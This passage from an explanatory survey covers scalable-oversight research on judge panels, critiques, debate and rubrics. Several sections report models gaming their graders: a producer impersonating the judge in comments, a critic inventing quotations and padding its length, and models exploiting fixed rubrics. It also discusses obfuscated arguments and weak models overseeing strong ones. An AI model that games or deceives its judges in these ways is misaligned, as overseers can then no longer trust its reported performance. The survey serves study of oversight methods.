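The veto still misses more than two-thirds of the mistakes. Its scores are accurate largely because it wrongly accepts about 5% of all feedback and wrongly rejects about 4%, so the errors nearly cancel out. If it missed the same share of mistakes and rejected the same share of valid feedback, it would give a score of about 85% to a model whose feedback was valid only 60% of the time. The right number of votes for a veto therefore depends on the models producing the feedback, and Jain and colleagues needed gold labels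 to choose it.

They did better by estimating each judge's error rates. Every reported score gives an equation like the one at the start of this section. With 14 producers and 14 judges, there are 196 equations and 42 unknowns: 14 true scores and two error rates per judge. They then solved for the values that best fit the equations, while keeping them close to the gold labels where those exist.

The largest error was 15.8 points without gold labels, while the error on the sixth producer averaged 1.2 points when the other five had them. Correcting scores this way assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every producer. That seems to have roughly held here, where the six true scores ranged only from 86.5% to 95.4%, but it might not hold for a much stronger producer.

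### Learning whom to trust from agreement

It is sometimes possible to estimate graders' accuracy from how often they agree, with few or no gold labels. Suppose graders A, B and C mark work that is right half the time. Each is equally accurate on right and wrong work, and their mistakes are independent. For any two of them,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

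If A and B agree on 74% of the work, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2 × A's accuracy − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (It assumes that the graders do better than chance, since three graders who were always reversed would agree just as often.)

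*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, a system that uses a more general version of this idea. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and judge models graded them. Weaver discarded uninformative graders, estimated the accuracy of the rest from their agreement with one another, and chose the answer most likely to be right. It used gold labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the answers were right.

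| How to choose an answer | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Average ten leading reward models equally | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Choose a right answer whenever there is one | 91.9% |

Giving more weight to accurate graders evidently helped a great deal. But Weaver had to find a good answer among 100, which is easier in one respect than estimating a producer's score, because Weaver can reject many right answers and still choose a right one. Weaver also had trouble on a harder maths test, where few of the answers were right. Adding graders brought diminishing returns, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to biases the graders share on hard questions.

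This method can be badly wrong when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose B and C always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, while A is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs. A then agrees with each of them on 74% of the work. From these agreement rates, the formula estimates B and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at 74%, which ranks the most accurate grader last.

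*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that without independence, the verdicts can establish only a range for the true score. Narrowing that range requires reliable outside information about the judges' accuracy.

### When judges make the same mistakes

A common way to measure how much judges' shared mistakes matter is to calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth:

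effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.391, so the nine judges were again worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so adding more judges with this correlation could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 votes.

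Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Model family, prompt style and training seed did not fully explain the errors they shared.

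If judges depend on one another in a stable way, a statistical model can allow for it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, weight pairs of votes as well as single votes:

log-odds that the work is good = c + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ dⱼₖvⱼvₖ

Each vote v is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The weight of one judge's vote is a, and d adjusts the score when two judges both accept. If the two usually make the same mistakes, a negative d can keep their agreement from counting twice.

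Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making mistakes however many judges it uses, even if each judge does better than chance. In a simplified version of their example, 60% of judges reject each bad piece of work. Nearly all judges accept 90% of good pieces, and nearly all reject the other 10%. Majority voting gets that 10% wrong. A method that models the dependence between judges can learn that near-unanimous rejection is a sign of good work in this example, because bad work always splits the judges.

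The approach was tested with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the weights were estimated without gold labels. It was 91.2% accurate at judging whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82.0% for a weighted vote that assumed the judges were independent. It also improved accuracy from 69.4% to 79.2% on toxic comments and from 73.7% to 80.1% on news summaries. People could label all three kinds of material fairly easily, so the tests don't show how well the approach works on material beyond the judges' ability.

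A shared bias can still look like quality in a model of the votes. If all the judges favor long answers, their agreement may reflect length rather than quality, and *VoirDire* (2026) proves that their scores alone can't distinguish the two. VoirDire changes surface features such as length or formatting while trying to keep the quality the same, and measures how the scores change. This improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over other ways of combining judges, but it can only correct for features that someone thought to vary.

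No voting rule can catch a mistake that every judge accepts. In Jain and colleagues' study, all 14 judges accepted the same invalid feedback in about 26% of cases. Letting any single judge veto a piece of feedback would have caught the other 74%, but it could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback.

Combining judges doesn't necessarily save many gold labels either. PPI can treat a panel's verdict like a single judge's, so the savings still depend on how strongly that verdict correlates with the gold labels. For the four-vote veto, the published rates imply a squared correlation (ρ²) of about 0.08, so 300 gold labels combined with the panel's verdicts would be only as informative as about 326 gold labels alone.

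Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could save effort by having experts label the outputs on which judges disagree most. Those labels would help show which judges to trust, but they would miss mistakes that all the judges accept.

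## Helping the grader with critiques, debate and clearer answers

One can make the work easier to grade instead of correcting scores afterwards. A good reference answer helps a judge model a lot, but someone has to be able to write it. Other kinds of help don't require one. A second model can point out flaws or argue against the work, the producer can write more clearly, or an expert can replace one hard judgement with a list of easier ones.

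### Sandwiching

Methods for helping graders judge work that nobody can label are hard to test. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test them, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, and experts are involved only at the end, to check the results. If the aided non-experts match the experts, the same method might also work on tasks that have no experts. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

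*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with a model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story.

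| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or people with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed 55% of the gap between one person and the experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. People learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a separate conversation to keep the model from sticking to its earlier answers.

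The help also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the group's vote was wrong 19% of the time. Some people accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check.

The experiment was small, with four people per test and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model. They also showed people the right answer after each question, although accuracy hardly improved as they answered more questions. Nobody could provide such answers for work beyond all available experts.

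### Critiques

A critique points out particular flaws, so the grader only has to confirm them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in short summaries, with or without eight critiques from a model. Other workers had written some of the summaries to be misleading, planting a hard-to-spot flaw in each. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

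With the model's critiques, people made more valid criticisms per summary, 0.96 instead of 0.62. They weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested, since the workers who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the aided criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones. Most people could have graded these summaries properly in about ten minutes, so the critiques probably saved them effort more than they helped them do something they couldn't do alone. People still overlooked more than half of the planted flaws.

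McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied programming, where the reviewer often lacks knowledge too. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a review should catch. The researchers then used RLHF to train a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques. Human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT or even ordinary ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the people's shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries.

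A critic can catch more bugs simply by complaining more. Longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. If the grader accepts the critiques, reports of real bugs raise its true negative rate and reports of invented bugs lower its true positive rate. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

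The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second raters who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by as much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This difference may overstate how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some raters may have accepted problems it had made up.

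A critique can't help with flaws the critic notices but doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two summaries and choosing between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other had the model criticise each summary and a person judge how serious the criticism was. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, so the estimates seem to have contained information that the critiques left out, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The result was the same on logic puzzles but reversed on addition and reading questions. The model may have suspected flaws it couldn't name, for instance because it recognised the style of a worker who often wrote poor summaries.

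### Debate and consultancy

The grader may not be able to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so letting someone answer the critic may help. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a grader picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer without an opponent.

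Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on QuALITY. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the consultant had to defend the wrong one half the time. A debate lasted three rounds, and a tool marked quotations that appeared in the story.

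| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Persuasiveness here means how often a debater wins, so a developer could increase it without an answer key.

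The judges in this experiment lacked information more than ability. A judge who sees a verified quotation knows that the words are in the story, and if one debater quotes misleadingly, the other can quote the next line. Quotations don't help a judge who can already see every line of a proof and still can't tell whether it is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included maths, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these problems, which suggests that part of its earlier success came from retrieving hidden evidence.

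Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. A consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so it misleads the judge more often than a good producer arguing for its own answer would.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, avoids both problems. The judge sees the whole task and the proposed answer. The same model plays both the producer, which argues for its own answer, and the critic, which may agree or disagree. In the consultancy version, the producer defends its answer without a critic.

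The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct answers and its F1 on wrong ones. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

| Task | Producer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone, producer / judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
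|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

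Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in two. Where it helped, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. When judges heard only the producer, they had become more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong.

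The capability gap doesn't explain the pattern. In the first two pairings, the producer solved about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, but debate helped only one of those judges. It also wasn't enough for checking to be easier than producing, because all five of the stronger models were better at checking answers than at finding them.

Debate seems to have needed a critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and a judge that checked what the critic said. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 91–100% of the correct debate verdicts that researchers reviewed. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less with a critic than without one. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion as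 if it were a witness's testimony.

The paper treats this condition as a hypothesis because it has only five pairings. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of a better critic from other differences in ability.

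Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. One independent critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit with less computation. On the programming problems, a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit as a critic, even though it doubled the computation spent on consultancy.

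With a critic's help, the successful judges scored within about 3 macro-F1 points of the critic itself, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly with similar results. A separate judge is more useful if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics could argue for whatever they believed, so the study can't show how well the judges would have resisted a dishonest one.

### Training against a critic

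Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens when the producer and the critic both learn from the judge's verdicts. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting a judge's mistakes to earn reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and gave eight verdicts on each answer. The producer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If the judge called an answer correct in six of the eight verdicts, the producer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

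Without a critic, the producer soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate produced about 45% of the improvement that the answer key did.

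The absence of a later fall in accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop ordinary training. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones also stayed stable for much longer.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limiting it to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received more reward for attacking them.

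The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the producer's solution. A rebuttal from the producer helped this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the normal one. This fits the earlier finding that rebuttals add little when the judge is good at checking. Rebuttals may matter more when the judge has to rely on what the two sides tell it.

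Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the producer became more accurate but the critic increasingly misled the judge. They suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues used easier problems and limited their model's reasoning. Together, the results suggest that debate training can either help or mislead the judge. The capability gap here was also small, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems on its own.

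### Wider gaps and tangled arguments

Debate may work less well as that gap grows. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often weaker models successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games, including a debate and a search for backdoors hidden in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

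One reason to expect this is that a strong debater can make an argument too complicated to refute, which researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a debater supports a false claim with 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. A grader who checks one step at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the wrong step. It can object that such a long argument probably contains a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could make the same objection to a sound argument.

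Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed prover–estimator debate as a solution. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole argument without finding the mistake. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

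The estimates would have to be very accurate. An estimate of 99.9% for each step instead of 99% would have put the chance that the whole argument was sound at 90%. The proposal is theoretical, and the debate experiments above didn't test it. Those experiments used short exchanges about a single answer, so they also provide little evidence of how well judges would cope with a deliberately tangled argument.

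### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train the producer to write answers that a weak grader can follow, as Kirchner and colleagues did in 2024 with a method called a prover–verifier game. A grader who can follow each step can find mistakes without a critic. But a producer rewarded only for convincing the grader could learn to write wrong answers that are clear and convincing.

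Making answers checkable can also make them less accurate. A producer may know a difficult method that works and a simple one that often fails. If the grader can follow only the simple one, training will favour it. When Kenton and colleagues had their producer set out its solutions in short numbered steps, without a critic, its accuracy peaked below that of ordinary training and then fell quickly. They suspect that keeping to the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. They were testing a formatting instruction, not a prover–verifier game, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a producer would lose in such a game.

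Giving up some accuracy for clarity would be worthwhile in some cases. A hospital might prefer a treatment plan that its doctors can check to a slightly better one that they can't. But there is little reason to make that trade for a competition problem with a known answer.

### Rubrics

An expert can write a rubric once, and graders can then check many answers against it. But when developers train a model on a fixed rubric, the model can learn to score higher without giving better answers. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories that scored well on a rubric. Its reward rose steadily, but the stories did not improve consistently according to a stronger judge model. When they trained on one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about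 100 training steps and then declined.

They therefore added criteria in stages. The producer wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on each criterion. A story's reward was

½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier criteria

They added another criterion every 100 steps, before the producer could exploit the current one too heavily. With five criteria in use, the newest counted for 50% of the reward and each of the others for 12.5%.

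The stories kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred them to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. The evidence that adding criteria in stages works better than a fixed rubric comes from judge models, because the annotators didn't compare stories from the two methods. One judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the staged version in 71.4% of comparisons.

The method also raised HealthBench scores by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each question. Some of that gain may not carry over to other medical questions, because the researchers based their 13 training criteria on the rubrics HealthBench uses for scoring.

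In this experiment, a judge no better than the original producer could still help improve the producer. The judge only had to tell which of two stories had, say, the clearer plot, not know how to write a better one. Comparing answers in pairs doesn't always protect against reward hacking, though. Kenton and colleagues found that on maths problems it made their producer exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. An appealing style is part of what makes a story good, which may be why pairwise comparison worked better for fiction.

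### What each kind of help requires

All of these methods leave the grader with something to judge, and they differ mainly in what that is.

| Help | What the grader must be able to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a model | Ask useful questions and notice inconsistent replies | The grader becomes overconfident |
| Critiques | Tell a real flaw from an invented one | The critic invents flaws or leaves out ones it noticed |
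| Debate over hidden text | Weigh verified quotations from both sides | It may help less when the grader already has all the evidence |
| A critic for visible work | Check the critic's claims | The critic is no better than the grader, or the grader takes its word |
| Answers written to be checked | Follow simple steps | The producer gives up accuracy or writes clear mistakes |
| Rubrics | Tell whether each requirement is met | The rubric leaves something out and the producer exploits the gap |

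Critiques and debate help most when a grader couldn't have found a flaw alone but can recognise it once someone points it out. Heawood drew a map that let readers see the gap in Kempe's proof for themselves. If he had only said that there was a gap, most readers would have had to decide whether to believe him.

A grader that can check neither the work nor the critic's claims about it can only decide whether to trust the critic. If it always accepts the critic's verdict, it will repeat all of the critic's mistakes and so have the same true positive and true negative rates. A rubric or a clearer answer may help such a grader more, if each requirement or step is simple enough for it to judge. This is easier to achieve for a medical reply than for a new proof, where the hard part may be a single step that nobody knows how to simplify.
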